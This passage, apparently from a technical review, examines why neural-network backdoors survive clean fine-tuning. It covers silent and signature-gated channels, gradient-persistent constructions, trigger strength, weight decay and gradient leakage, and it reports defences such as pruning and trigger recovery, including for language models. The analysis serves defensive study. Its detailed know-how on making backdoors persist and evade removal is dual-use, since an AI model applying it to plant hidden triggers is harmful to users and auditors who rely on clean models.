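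Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible, so a defender's clean data will not contain one by accident, and neither will any data the defender could construct. On all this data, the check's final sum is negative. If a ReLU or a threshold gate follows, its output is 0, and so are the gradients for the weights inside the check. This is the same as the one-neuron example with a negative bias, except that the channel's silence depends on a cryptographic assumption.

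In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a working version alongside an image classifier. On CIFAR-10 images with a signature in the wrong place, accuracy was 92.29%, about the same as without the backdoor. With a valid signature in the right place, accuracy fell to 0.80%. They also used the design as a watermark, which is a backdoor that an owner plants to show that a model is theirs. They proved that the watermark persists through any change to the classifier.

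The signature check shares no weights with the classifier, so changing the classifier's weights does not affect the check. This proof is correct, but it assumes that the user changes only the classifier. Someone with access to the whole system could find the check and delete it, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications work only if outsiders cannot see inside the system.

They also say that the watermark does not protect against distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The check has no effect on the answers to ordinary inputs, which protects the backdoor from clean updates but also prevents the new model from learning it.

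### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues went on to prove a more general result, for networks made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. They call a network with weights **w** persistent under a loss ℓ if every weight has a gradient of zero:

$$\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}) = 0$$

By their Theorem 5.7, any such network *N* has a counterpart *N′* that gives the same output on every input and is persistent under every loss. The counterpart is one layer deeper and roughly three times as large. If *N* contains a backdoor, so does *N′*, and no number of gradient-descent steps on *N′* will remove it.

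The proof builds *N′* from three identical copies of *N*, side by side, all reading the same input. A final gate takes the majority of their outputs, which are each 0 or 1:

$$y_1 + y_2 + y_3 \geq \tfrac{3}{2}$$

It then checks that no single weight can affect the result.

Changing a weight inside one of the copies, by any amount, can alter only that copy's output. The other two copies still agree, so the majority stays the same.

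The remaining weights are those of the final gate. Since the copies are identical, their outputs are all 0 or all 1, and the sum is either 0 or 3. The gate gives the right answer with any threshold between 0 and 3. If the coefficient on one copy changes from 1 to *c*, the sum becomes *c* + 2 when all the copies output 1, which still reaches a threshold of 3/2 as long as *c* is above −1/2.

Changing any one weight slightly therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input, so the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the output is also zero. The proof does not cover weight decay, which acts on the weights directly. Small numerical errors don't matter, because any single weight can move by almost 3/2 without changing the output.

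### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers changes to one weight at a time. This is enough for gradient descent, because each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. The proof does not apply when a defender changes many weights at once. Random noise added to the whole network could flip two of the three copies on the same input, which would flip the majority.

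This theorem depends mostly on the threshold gates. A threshold gate's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side of the jump. A tiny change in a weight therefore has no effect unless some weighted sum is exactly at a gate's threshold. Even a single copy of such a network has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent could not have trained it. The three copies protect against those exact ties and against larger changes to one weight.

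Three copies offer no such protection when their outputs are smooth. Suppose each copy outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the last layer averages them. A change that raises one copy's output by 0.03 raises the average by 0.01. The gradient on that copy's weights is a third of what it would be in the original network, which is enough for training to change them.

A user would also notice a network with no gradient anywhere. People often fine-tune a model to improve its accuracy or adapt it to their own data. If the network were built according to the theorem, its loss on a given set of examples would stay exactly the same after every step, at any learning rate, and the user would reasonably conclude that something was wrong.

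An attacker has more use for a model that learns normally except in its hidden channel, as in the signature design. Zero gradients in one part of a network would not stand out, because ordinary networks contain many inactive neurons. The first neurons that Liu and colleagues pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs.

Whether such a channel can be completely silent depends on the activation function. A ReLU neuron that stops responding to all of its training data stops learning, which engineers call the "dying ReLU problem". To avoid this, modern networks increasingly use smoother functions, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out. Many current language models use one called SiLU:

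$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This function approaches zero for large negative sums but does not reach it. At a sum of −5, its output is about −0.03 and its slope is about the same size. At −10, both are below 0.0005 in magnitude.

With smooth activation functions, clean data can change a silent channel, so the argument is only that it does so slowly. If the neuron in the earlier example used SiLU and had a clean sum of −10, the gradient on its bias would be about 0.00004 in size, compared with 0.1 when the ReLU was on. At the same learning rate, 10,000 steps of clean training would move the bias by only about 0.04. Optimisers that rescale small gradients could move it faster.

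Current language models have some neurons that are nearly silent in this sense. In *Lazarus, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) call a neuron dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, and they showed that such neurons can hold a backdoor. In two models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, they could switch off 128 neurons in the last feed-forward layer with almost no effect on next-word probabilities.

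Zeng and colleagues name fine-pruning as the closest existing defence. They add that a neuron with little effect on ordinary predictions is a candidate for pruning, but this does not show that a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

Another weakness of the signature design is that someone who reads the weights may be able to spot the check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect even with full access to the weights. However, they proved persistence only for the signature design and left open how far these other backdoors can survive gradient descent.

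Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that these hidden designs were also limited to networks with one hidden layer. Their own construction works in deeper networks. It places the secret in the first layer, a random matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen while the other layers learn. Anyone who holds the secret can change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which is different from making a trigger produce a chosen label.

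Bogdanov and colleagues prove that training the later layers cannot remove this backdoor, but only for networks whose first layer stays frozen. The backdoor survives because that layer is frozen, not because the channel is silent. Every clean input passes through the first layer, so if a user unfroze it, it would receive gradients from clean data.

Eggen and colleagues adapted one of Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoor designs to two widely used image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer. They amplified a direction inside the trained network that already separated two of its classes. Clean images of those classes vary along this direction, so the channel is not silent. Even so, the backdoor kept a high attack success rate through five epochs of clean fine-tuning. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a backdoor is harder to remove when it lies along a direction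 the model depends on.

They accept that fine-tuning would succeed with enough epochs. A related design from Choudhary and colleagues was less durable in one case, where fine-tuning for 20 epochs on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%.

Pruning did not remove Eggen and colleagues' backdoors either. The attack success rate stayed at 44% or more in all 16 of their tests. Some of that success would have remained without any backdoor, because their triggers also worked on the clean versions of the models, at rates from 0% to 96%.

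## The case that a stronger trigger signal is harder to remove

Some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning in channels that clean data activates, so inactivity on clean data cannot explain every case. According to the strong-signal view, these backdoors may survive because the trigger produces a signal so large that clean training can weaken it without changing the model's answer.

Researchers use "strong" to describe at least three properties: activation separation, trigger margin and weight size. These properties affect removal differently, and a backdoor can have one without the others.

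### Separation, margin and weight size

A neuron has a wide activation separation if it responds very differently to triggered and clean inputs. Hong and colleagues measure this by fitting a bell curve to the neuron's activations on each kind of input and subtracting the overlap of the two curves from 1. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the separation is 0.68. If the centres are 6 apart, it is 0.997, and moving them further apart barely increases it.

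Overlap between clean and triggered activations helps fine-tuning remove a backdoor because it causes mistakes on clean data. If some clean stop signs activate the sticker neuron as much as a stickered sign does, the model classifies them as speed limit signs, and fine-tuning corrects those mistakes by weakening the neuron. Wide separation prevents these mistakes, but the neuron may still be active on clean data. For example, clean and triggered activations centred on 10 and 16 are as well separated as those centred on 0 and 6, but a neuron with a clean activation of 10 still receives gradient from clean data.

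The trigger margin determines how much of its signal a backdoor can lose and still work. Suppose the trigger adds 20 to the target logit, and adding 8 is enough to change the answer. Fine-tuning could then remove up to 60% of the signal, and the trigger would still change the answer. If the trigger added only 9, losing more than about 11% would disable the backdoor. Hardware-triggered backdoors, which rely on rounding differences, have very weak signals, and a single fine-tuning step removes most of them.

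A large margin also makes a low attack success rate harder to interpret. If fine-tuning cuts the push from 20 to just under 8, the attack success rate drops to zero, but about 40% of the signal remains. Other triggers may still work, as Abad and colleagues found after defences had neutralised the original one.

Finally, the individual weights along the channel can be large. A push of 20 can be the product of weights of 4 and 5, or of 0.4 and 50. A disturbance that does not grow with the weights changes large ones by a smaller fraction. Random noise of about 0.1, for example, changes a weight of 4 by 2.5% and a weight of 0.4 by 25%. Large weights have no such advantage under weight decay, which removes the same fraction of every weight.

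### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong and colleagues argue that a backdoor should use neurons whose activations differ widely between clean and triggered inputs and stay near zero on clean ones. In the networks they started from, clean and triggered activations overlapped heavily, even in the neurons that responded most to the trigger. They expected fine-tuning to undo a backdoor that relied on such neurons. The neurons in their finished backdoors had a separation above 0.99 and clean activations close to zero, which was meant to keep the gradient small.

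They then fine-tuned their models for five epochs on the whole test set and compared them with models backdoored by poisoned data. These are the attack success rates for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Handcrafted, before | Handcrafted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Checkerboard | 98% | 82% | 97% | 88% |
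| Random pattern | 99% | 85% | 96% | 89% |
| Watermark | 100% | 96% | 100% | 92% |

Across all of Hong and colleagues' datasets, the handcrafted backdoors finished as much as 6 points ahead of the poisoned ones, except for the watermark on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned model did better. They summarise the results as a fall of about 11% for handcrafted backdoors and at most 16% for poisoned ones, although the largest fall for a handcrafted backdoor in their tables is 9 points.

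This modestly supports the strong-signal view. Every backdoor in the test still worked at least 82% of the time after five epochs, so the test could not show much difference between the two types. There is also only one figure for each model, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 6-point lead is due to chance.

A more serious problem is that every handcrafted model had both wide separation and near-zero clean activations, so the results can't show which property helped. Comparing them with the poisoned models doesn't settle this either, because the two groups differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of signal strength, an experiment would need to vary separation while holding clean activations fixed, and then do the reverse, but Hong and colleagues report no such experiment.

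Their backdoors were also only partly silent on clean data, since the near-silent neurons were all just before the final layer. Convolutional layers use filters, which are small sets of weights applied across the whole image. The researchers avoided filters that clean data activates only weakly, because fine-pruning would delete those first. Clean data activates the filters they used, and ordinary neurons depend on them too, so clean training can change those filters. This may be why the attack success rate fell at all.

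After fine-pruning had lowered clean accuracy by 5%, the handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time. Their success rate was 9 to 27 points higher than that of poisoned backdoors on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10.

The handcrafted backdoors did resist random changes. Hong and colleagues added noise to all the weights until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, and every backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time. They had expected this because their edits changed a few weights by more than earlier attacks had. When they instead capped the largest weights until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, the backdoors still worked at least 86% of the time.

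Hong and colleagues concede that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor if it runs long enough, reasoning that it then amounts to training from scratch. They are probably right about their own backdoors but wrong about a completely silent channel, because fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights rather than random ones.

### A proof that does not depend on strength

In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied a channel made of one neuron per layer, all of them inactive on clean inputs. These neurons take no input from the rest of the network. An amplification factor sets how much the signal grows from one layer to the next, so it is a direct measure of the signal's strength.

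Their Proposition 3 concerns fine-tuning on a dataset in which no example activates the channel. It states that such fine-tuning leaves the parameters of the channel's neurons unchanged. The proof has two premises:

- No training example activates the channel.
- The output of the channel's neurons does not depend on any neuron outside it.

These premises imply that the loss has zero gradient for every weight in the channel, so gradient descent does not change those weights. The second premise matters as much as the first because it rules out the damage through shared neurons that the erasure view predicts.

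The amplification factor appears in neither premise. By this argument, silence and isolation protect a channel from the clean gradient equally well whether its signal is weak or strong.

The proposition holds only for fine-tuning without weight decay. Cao and colleagues define fine-tuning as minimising the average loss on the clean dataset, with no penalty on the size of the weights. Weight decay changes the channel's weights even if the channel is completely silent.

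The first premise nearly always held in their experiments. No CIFAR-10 test image and none of 50,000 ImageNet images activated the channel, but in one network, 1 of 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, did. If that rate held generally, a defender with 2,500 images would have about a 22% chance of including at least one such image, and a defender with 60,000 would expect about six.

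Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a handwritten-digit classifier on the entire MNIST training set with a learning rate of 0.01. The silent channel's attack success rate stayed high throughout, while that of a handcrafted backdoor made with Hong and colleagues' method declined as training went on. On CIFAR-10, the silent channel's success rate was 100% after both fine-tuning and fine-pruning, while the handcrafted backdoor's was 88% after fine-tuning and 84% after fine-pruning.

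These results fit the proposition, but strength may still play a role, because the silent channel is also extremely strong. In the default setting, the trigger raises the target logit by 100 and lowers every other logit by 100. Cao and colleagues varied the amplification factor and found that the attack success rate rose with it and then levelled off, but they measured this without fine-tuning the models. Nobody has shown whether a weaker version would have survived fine-tuning as well.

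A large push could help a backdoor survive even when the channel's own weights stay fixed, because fine-tuning changes the rest of the network. Suppose the logits on a clean stop sign are 4 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", and the trigger adds 6 to "speed limit", so the model predicts "speed limit". If fine-tuning makes the model more confident and raises the "stop" logit to 10, a push of 6 is no longer enough, but a push of 20 would still work.

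### What strength is worth under weight decay

When a channel is completely silent, weight decay is the only part of the usual update that shrinks its weights. We can then calculate how much longer a stronger channel lasts.

In the one-neuron example, the trigger's push was about 20, the product of a trigger weight of 4 and an output weight of 5. Each step of weight decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay constant. Starting from a push of *P*₀, the push after *n* steps is

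$$P_n = P_0\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^{2n} \approx P_0\, e^{-2\eta\lambda n}$$

The backdoor fails when this falls to the push needed to change the answer, *P*\*. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(P_0 / P^*)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay constant of 0.0005, the denominator is 0.00001. If changing the answer takes a push of 8, the number of steps depends on the initial push as follows:

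| Initial push | Trigger margin | Steps until the backdoor fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 0.1 | about 1,200 |
| 10 | 2 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | 12 | about 92,000 |
| 40 | 32 | about 161,000 |
| 80 | 72 | about 230,000 |

The time needed to remove the backdoor grows logarithmically with the trigger's push. Doubling the push from 20 to 40 adds about 69,000 steps, and so does each further doubling.

All of these numbers are large compared with a normal repair. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, a study of pruning, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned comparison models for 20 epochs on 500 images in batches of 128, which is only about 80 steps. At the settings above, 80 steps of weight decay would reduce a push of 20 to 19.98 and leave the push of 8.1 above 8. In a short repair, weight decay makes almost no difference to a silent channel at any strength.

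A defender who could run 92,000 steps might do better to train a new model. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, trained their CIFAR-10 models from scratch in about 78,000 steps (200 epochs with batches of 128).

The learning rate matters more than the initial strength. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1, the peak rate in super-fine-tuning, cuts the number of steps from 92,000 to about 9,200. Doubling the initial strength would then raise the number only to about 16,000. A defender could also increase the decay constant, but this would also shrink the weights the model uses to recognize clean inputs, and the clean loss would have to keep restoring them.

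Weight decay weakens a channel faster when it has more layers. If the push of 20 is the product of ten weights instead of two, all ten shrink at once, and the backdoor fails after about 18,000 steps. An attacker who amplifies the signal a little in every layer therefore loses it sooner than one who gets the same push from two weights.

The calculation also leaves out the bias. A silent neuron often has a negative bias, and many training recipes exempt biases from weight decay. Suppose the trigger weight is 5, the bias is −1 and the output weight is 5. The push is again (5 − 1) × 5 = 20. As the trigger weight shrinks, the fixed bias cancels a growing share of it, and the push falls to 8 after about 79,000 steps.

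### Strong channels that clean data activates

The strong-signal view is most useful for channels that are not silent, where it makes a distinct prediction. The best test so far is a variant that Cao and colleagues designed to resist pruning of inactive neurons. Clean inputs activate this variant's channel, but triggered inputs activate it far more strongly. On MNIST, the attack success rate was still 100% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

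This supports the claim that stronger signals are harder to remove better than the handcrafted backdoors do, because the channel is active on clean data. Some of its first-layer weights are in the thousands, so an ordinary update changes them by only a tiny fraction.

Another explanation is that the part of the channel that responds to the trigger is still inactive on clean images. MNIST digits are white shapes in the middle of a black square, and the trigger sits in the bottom right corner. In clean images, the pixels in that corner are therefore nearly always zero, and so is their contribution to the gradient. As in the one-neuron example, clean training may have left the weights on the trigger unchanged.

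A test on photographs would help settle this, because their corners are rarely blank. Cao and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 version whose clean activations were above zero and exceeded those of many other filters. It kept a 100% attack success rate and lost less than 1% of clean accuracy, and they report that fine-pruning failed against it. They give no attack success rate after fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that this version lacks their theoretical guarantee.

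A more direct comparison of strong and ordinary triggers is available in the fine-tuning results of Zheng and colleagues. One of their attacks, called Trojan, uses a trigger optimised to produce high activations in chosen neurons. Another is the plain patch trigger from Gu and colleagues' work. On the strong-signal view, Trojan should be harder to remove. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

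| Trigger | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Tiny ImageNet before | Tiny ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 100.00% | 2.16% | 99.89% | 99.26% |
| Trojan | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 3.45% |

The CIFAR-10 results are what the strong-signal view predicts, but the Tiny ImageNet results are the opposite. Zheng and colleagues used 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and they do not explain the reversal. Whether the attacker had optimised the trigger for high activations does not by itself account for these outcomes.

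The results of Min and colleagues also conflict with the simplest form of the strong-signal view. Their fine-tuning removed backdoors whose triggered images formed a cluster clearly separate from clean images, but not backdoors whose triggered images were mixed in with clean ones.

They also tried retraining only the final layer, with the features left unchanged. In models with clearly separate clusters, this brought the attack success rate below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. With 1% or 0.5% of the data poisoned, it did not reduce the attack success rate, which averaged 89.9% before and 90.9% after.

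Min and colleagues take this to mean that the final layer can easily disconnect separate features from the target class. But if the trigger's features had been zero on clean images, retraining the final layer on clean data would not have changed their weights. The clean and triggered images must therefore have shared some active features, even though they formed separate clusters.

Min and colleagues' result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' argument, because the two studies measure separation differently. Min and colleagues looked at two-dimensional maps of all the features, in which distance is only a rough guide to separation. Hong and colleagues measured single neurons and combined wide separation with near-zero activations on clean images. Triggered images can lie far from clean ones and still activate many of the same neurons.

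A trigger can also be strong because more of it is present in the input. *BadReasoner* (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a language model reason for longer as the trigger gets stronger. After fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, reasoning length still increased with trigger strength. A graded response can therefore survive a small amount of clean fine-tuning, though this result does not show that a weaker learned response would have been easier to remove.

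### The costs of a strong signal

When a neuron leaks on clean data, a larger output weight increases the gradient it receives. The gradient on its bias is the clean error times the output weight, and a larger weight also increases the clean error because the leak then adds more to the wrong logit.

Take a clean stop sign with logits of 4 for "stop", 1 for "warning" and 0 for "speed limit", and a neuron that leaks an activation of 0.1 into "speed limit":

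| Output weight | Added to "speed limit" | Probability of "speed limit" | Gradient on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.8% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 5 | 72% | 36 |

Doubling the output weight from 5 to 10 more than triples the gradient. At a weight of 50, the model misclassifies the clean sign, so the backdoor would show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

How much this gradient weakens the backdoor depends on which parameters it can change. In the one-neuron example, it only closes the leak sooner, which reduces the trigger's push by about 2%. The reduction is larger if clean images contain a little of whatever the neuron detects, because the gradient then also changes the weights that carry the trigger's signal.

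Strong channels are also easier to find. A small sticker can produce a large activation only if the network is very sensitive to small changes in the image. Zheng and colleagues measure this sensitivity for each filter with its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the filter's output to the change in the image that caused it. They calculate an upper limit on this constant from the weights alone.

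In a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with the patch trigger, the filters that changed most when the trigger appeared usually had unusually high limits. The defence deletes every filter whose limit is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. Fine-tuning on 500 clean images left the average attack success rate at 36.07%. On Tiny ImageNet, with the cutoff at five standard deviations, the defence cut the attack success rate from 97.47% to 1.89%.

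The defence worked less well against one attack that poisons images without changing their labels. A cutoff that preserved clean accuracy was harder to find, and the attack success rate stayed at about 10% in one test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this backdoor's filters were less sensitive, with lower Lipschitz constants than those of other attacks. The best cutoff also varied with the network, and was about nine standard deviations for one common design.

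Li and colleagues look for large weights instead. Their method relies on weight decay during the original training, which shrinks any weight that does not help lower the loss. In a clean model, a filter with large weights is therefore usually important for clean accuracy. A backdoor filter also has large weights, because it lowered the loss on the poisoned examples, but deleting it has little effect on clean accuracy. The defence searches for such filters, and it also exposes smaller backdoor filters and protects important clean ones. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, another defence, also relies on the observation that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights.

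With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average attack success rate of ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 98.83% to 4.03%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. It was least effective against two attacks that control the model's training, DFST and LIRA, which still succeeded 20.40% and 9.72% of the time after pruning. Li and colleagues note that the backdoor filters in these models may have smaller weights, which makes them hard to tell from filters that do nothing.

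Pruning by sensitivity did worse on the same two backdoors. In Li and colleagues' tests, DFST still worked 58.82% of the time after pruning, and LIRA 60.56%. A third attack, which disguises its poisoned images as ordinary ones, still worked 65.87% of the time. These three cases raised the method's average attack success rate to 21.41%. Zheng and colleagues had reported 2.81% for a different set of attacks.

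Cao and colleagues found another exception in a version of their silent channel that had small weights in the middle layers and got its strength from the output layer, which pruning by sensitivity does not touch. This version kept a high attack success rate on MNIST whatever the pruning cutoff. A defender could respond by also checking the output layer for a neuron with an unusually large influence on a single class.

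The risk of discovery limits how strong an attacker can make a channel. Hong and colleagues, for example, kept their edited weights within the range of the other weights in the same layer, since outliers would have been easy to spot. The distribution of weights in their models then looked much like a clean model's.

A distinct signal is also a good target for a defender who already knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a language model's average activations with and without the trigger. They found that a single direction in activation space captured most of the backdoor's effect. Editing the weights so that they no longer wrote to this direction required no fine-tuning and gave the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they tested.

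The backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting it outright made the model's answers more harmful, so Kim and colleagues had to protect the refusal directions separately. A backdoor can therefore be distinct enough to locate and still share directions with behaviour the defender wants to keep.

In some language models, a defender may be able to recover the trigger from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used only the base model for comparison and ranked tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, by the traces fine-tuning left in the weights. The trigger word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, and 18,686th in a model fine-tuned on ordinary data. A small edit based on the recovered token removed the backdoor, and every alternative the researchers tried failed.

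## How much clean gradient reaches the channel, and in which direction

A silent channel survives because clean data gives its weights no gradient, and a strong one may survive because the gradient removes too little of its signal. Both explanations concern the gradient's size, but its direction also matters because a clean update can leave a backdoor unchanged or strengthen it.

The direction only has meaning relative to a second gradient, which the defender never sees. The backdoor loss is the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's answer counts as correct. It is low while the backdoor works and rises as the backdoor weakens. One clean step moves the weights by −η times the clean gradient, so for a small step the change in the backdoor loss is

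$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle = -\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert \cos\theta$$

The inner product in angle brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The double bars denote a gradient's length, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, a clean gradient of length 0.5 and a backdoor gradient of length 0.2, the outcomes are:

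| Angle | Cosine | Change in backdoor loss per step | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.0005 | Strengthens it |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | None |
| 120° | −0.5 | +0.0005 | Weakens it |

Doubling the length of the clean gradient would double the changes at 60° and 120° without changing their signs. A weight in a silent channel has a clean gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the inner product. Any first-order effect on the backdoor must come from weights with a nonzero clean gradient.

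When the trigger margin is large, the backdoor loss is a poor measure of how much clean training has weakened the backdoor. Suppose the trigger puts the "speed limit" logit 16 above the "stop" logit, so that the backdoor loss is about 0.0000001. If clean training halves that margin to 8, the loss rises only to about 0.0003. The same formula works for the margin if the margin's gradient replaces the gradient of the backdoor loss.

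### Which clean images weaken a backdoor

The final layer of a classifier shows where the direction comes from. Let **x** be the features that the layer receives for a clean image, and let **s** be the direction in which the trigger shifts those features, by an amount β. If **w** holds the weights from the features to the target logit, the trigger's push is β⟨**w**, **s**⟩. A clean image with error δ on the target class changes **w** by −ηδ**x**, so the push changes by

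$$\Delta(\text{push}) = -\eta\,\beta\,\delta\,\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}\rangle$$

The error is positive for an image of any other class and negative for an image of the target class. The inner product is positive if the image's features lean the same way as the trigger and negative if they lean the opposite way. In the road-sign classifier, where the target is "speed limit", this gives four cases:

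| Clean image | Features lean with the trigger | Features lean against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Weakens the push | Strengthens the push |
| Speed-limit sign | Strengthens the push | Weakens the push |

With a learning rate of 0.01, a trigger shift of 10 and an inner product of 0.5, a stop sign that the model gives a 2% chance of being a speed limit (an error of 0.02) lowers the push by 0.001. A speed-limit sign that the model recognises with 90% confidence (an error of −0.1) raises the push by 0.005, enough to cancel the effect of five such stop signs. Leakage can therefore help a backdoor survive if it comes mainly from clean images of the target class.

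The training also changes the weights behind the other logits, so the full effect on the model's answer depends on how the push compares with the pushes on those logits.

### Sparse backdoors in nine models

An experiment by Choudhary and colleagues tests how much leakage matters. They hid backdoors in the final fully connected layers of three kinds of network, on three datasets, and left the earlier layers unchanged. They then fine-tuned only those final layers for 20 epochs on 390 to 730 clean images, about 1% of the size of the training set. They used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

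They also measured leakage on 512 clean test images for each model. Their measure is the size of the clean features' component along the backdoor's direction, as a fraction of the features' length. The table sets the attack success rates, averaged over ten runs, beside it:

| Dataset | Network | Before | After 20 epochs | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5% | Above 99% | 0.226 |
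| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 0.266 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 99.6% | Above 99% | 0.148 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 0.300 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.302 |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.178 |
| German road signs | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 0.195 |
| German road signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 0.312 |
| German road signs | Vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 0.112 |

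Only two of the nine backdoors ended below 5%. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is unreliable, but they do not explain why the outcomes differ so much.

Leakage explains some of the pattern. The vision transformer leaked least on every dataset, and its backdoors never fell below 56%. But on house numbers, the ConvNet and the ResNet leaked almost equally, yet one backdoor barely declined while the other nearly vanished. The ConvNet also leaked less on road signs than on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning removed most of its road-sign backdoor and barely weakened its CIFAR-10 backdoor, the opposite of what leakage would predict.

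One possible reason is that the leakage measure uses absolute values. It captures how much of a clean image lies along the backdoor's direction, but not whether that component has the same sign as the trigger's. Two models with equal leakage could therefore receive clean gradients that push their backdoors in opposite directions. Testing this would require the signed values for each class and the model's errors on the clean images.

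The amount of error on clean images doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning either. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ConvNet classified 74.1% of clean images correctly and the vision transformer 97.3%. The ConvNet's many mistakes should have produced much more gradient during fine-tuning, but both backdoors' success rates stayed above 99%.

The ConvNet results also fit poorly with the silent-channel view. On road signs, only 6% of the neurons that the attack could alter were active on at least 5% of clean images, compared with 65% on CIFAR-10. The road-sign backdoor therefore relied on neurons that clean images activated much less often. On that view it should have lasted longer, but it fell from 75.0% to 4.9%.

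Quiet neurons may not have been enough to preserve the road-sign backdoor because its signal also had to pass through later layers, which fine-tuning could change, and its target had to beat 42 other classes instead of nine. The backdoor was also less reliable from the start, with a success rate that varied widely between runs. A backdoor that starts weak is not always removed, though. The ConvNet's house-number backdoor started at a 75.5% success rate and lost only about four points, although some of that success did not come from the backdoor, because such triggers also fool clean ConvNets.

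### Weights that ordinary training barely moves

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) provides better evidence that the size of the gradient matters. It studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor through their updates. Once those devices stop taking part, the honest devices keep training the model, which has much the same effect as clean fine-tuning.

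One explanation of why backdoors fade starts with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. If honest training also uses that weight, any round may move it far enough to erase the backdoor, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with every round.

A small number of weights account for most of the norm of the gradient on clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor lasts longer if it relies on weights that clean updates barely move. In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. A backdoor that avoided the high-gradient weights stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and still worked occasionally after 170.

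This backdoor's gradient is small where the clean gradient is largest, so each term in their inner product is small, whatever its sign. The model still forgets the backdoor during clean fine-tuning, but more slowly, which is the effect small leakage should have.

The method also made single-word triggers possible. Earlier attacks of this kind could not use them because benign updates almost always overwrote what the model had learned about one word. The backdoor lasted longer only when the attack avoided a small share of the weights.

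In federated learning, the server sends out each round's combined update, so an attacker can see which weights honest training has just moved and use that to predict the next round. The supplier of a finished model can only guess which weights the recipient's data will move. That guess may be good if the recipient fine-tunes on the original task, but poor if the new data is very different. This is consistent with the earlier finding that backdoors fade more when the new training data differs from the old.

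### Triggers whose gradient agrees with clean training

A small clean gradient delays removal, but a gradient in the right direction could prevent it altogether. *BadCLIP++* gives an upper limit on how far one clean step can raise the backdoor loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \leq -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

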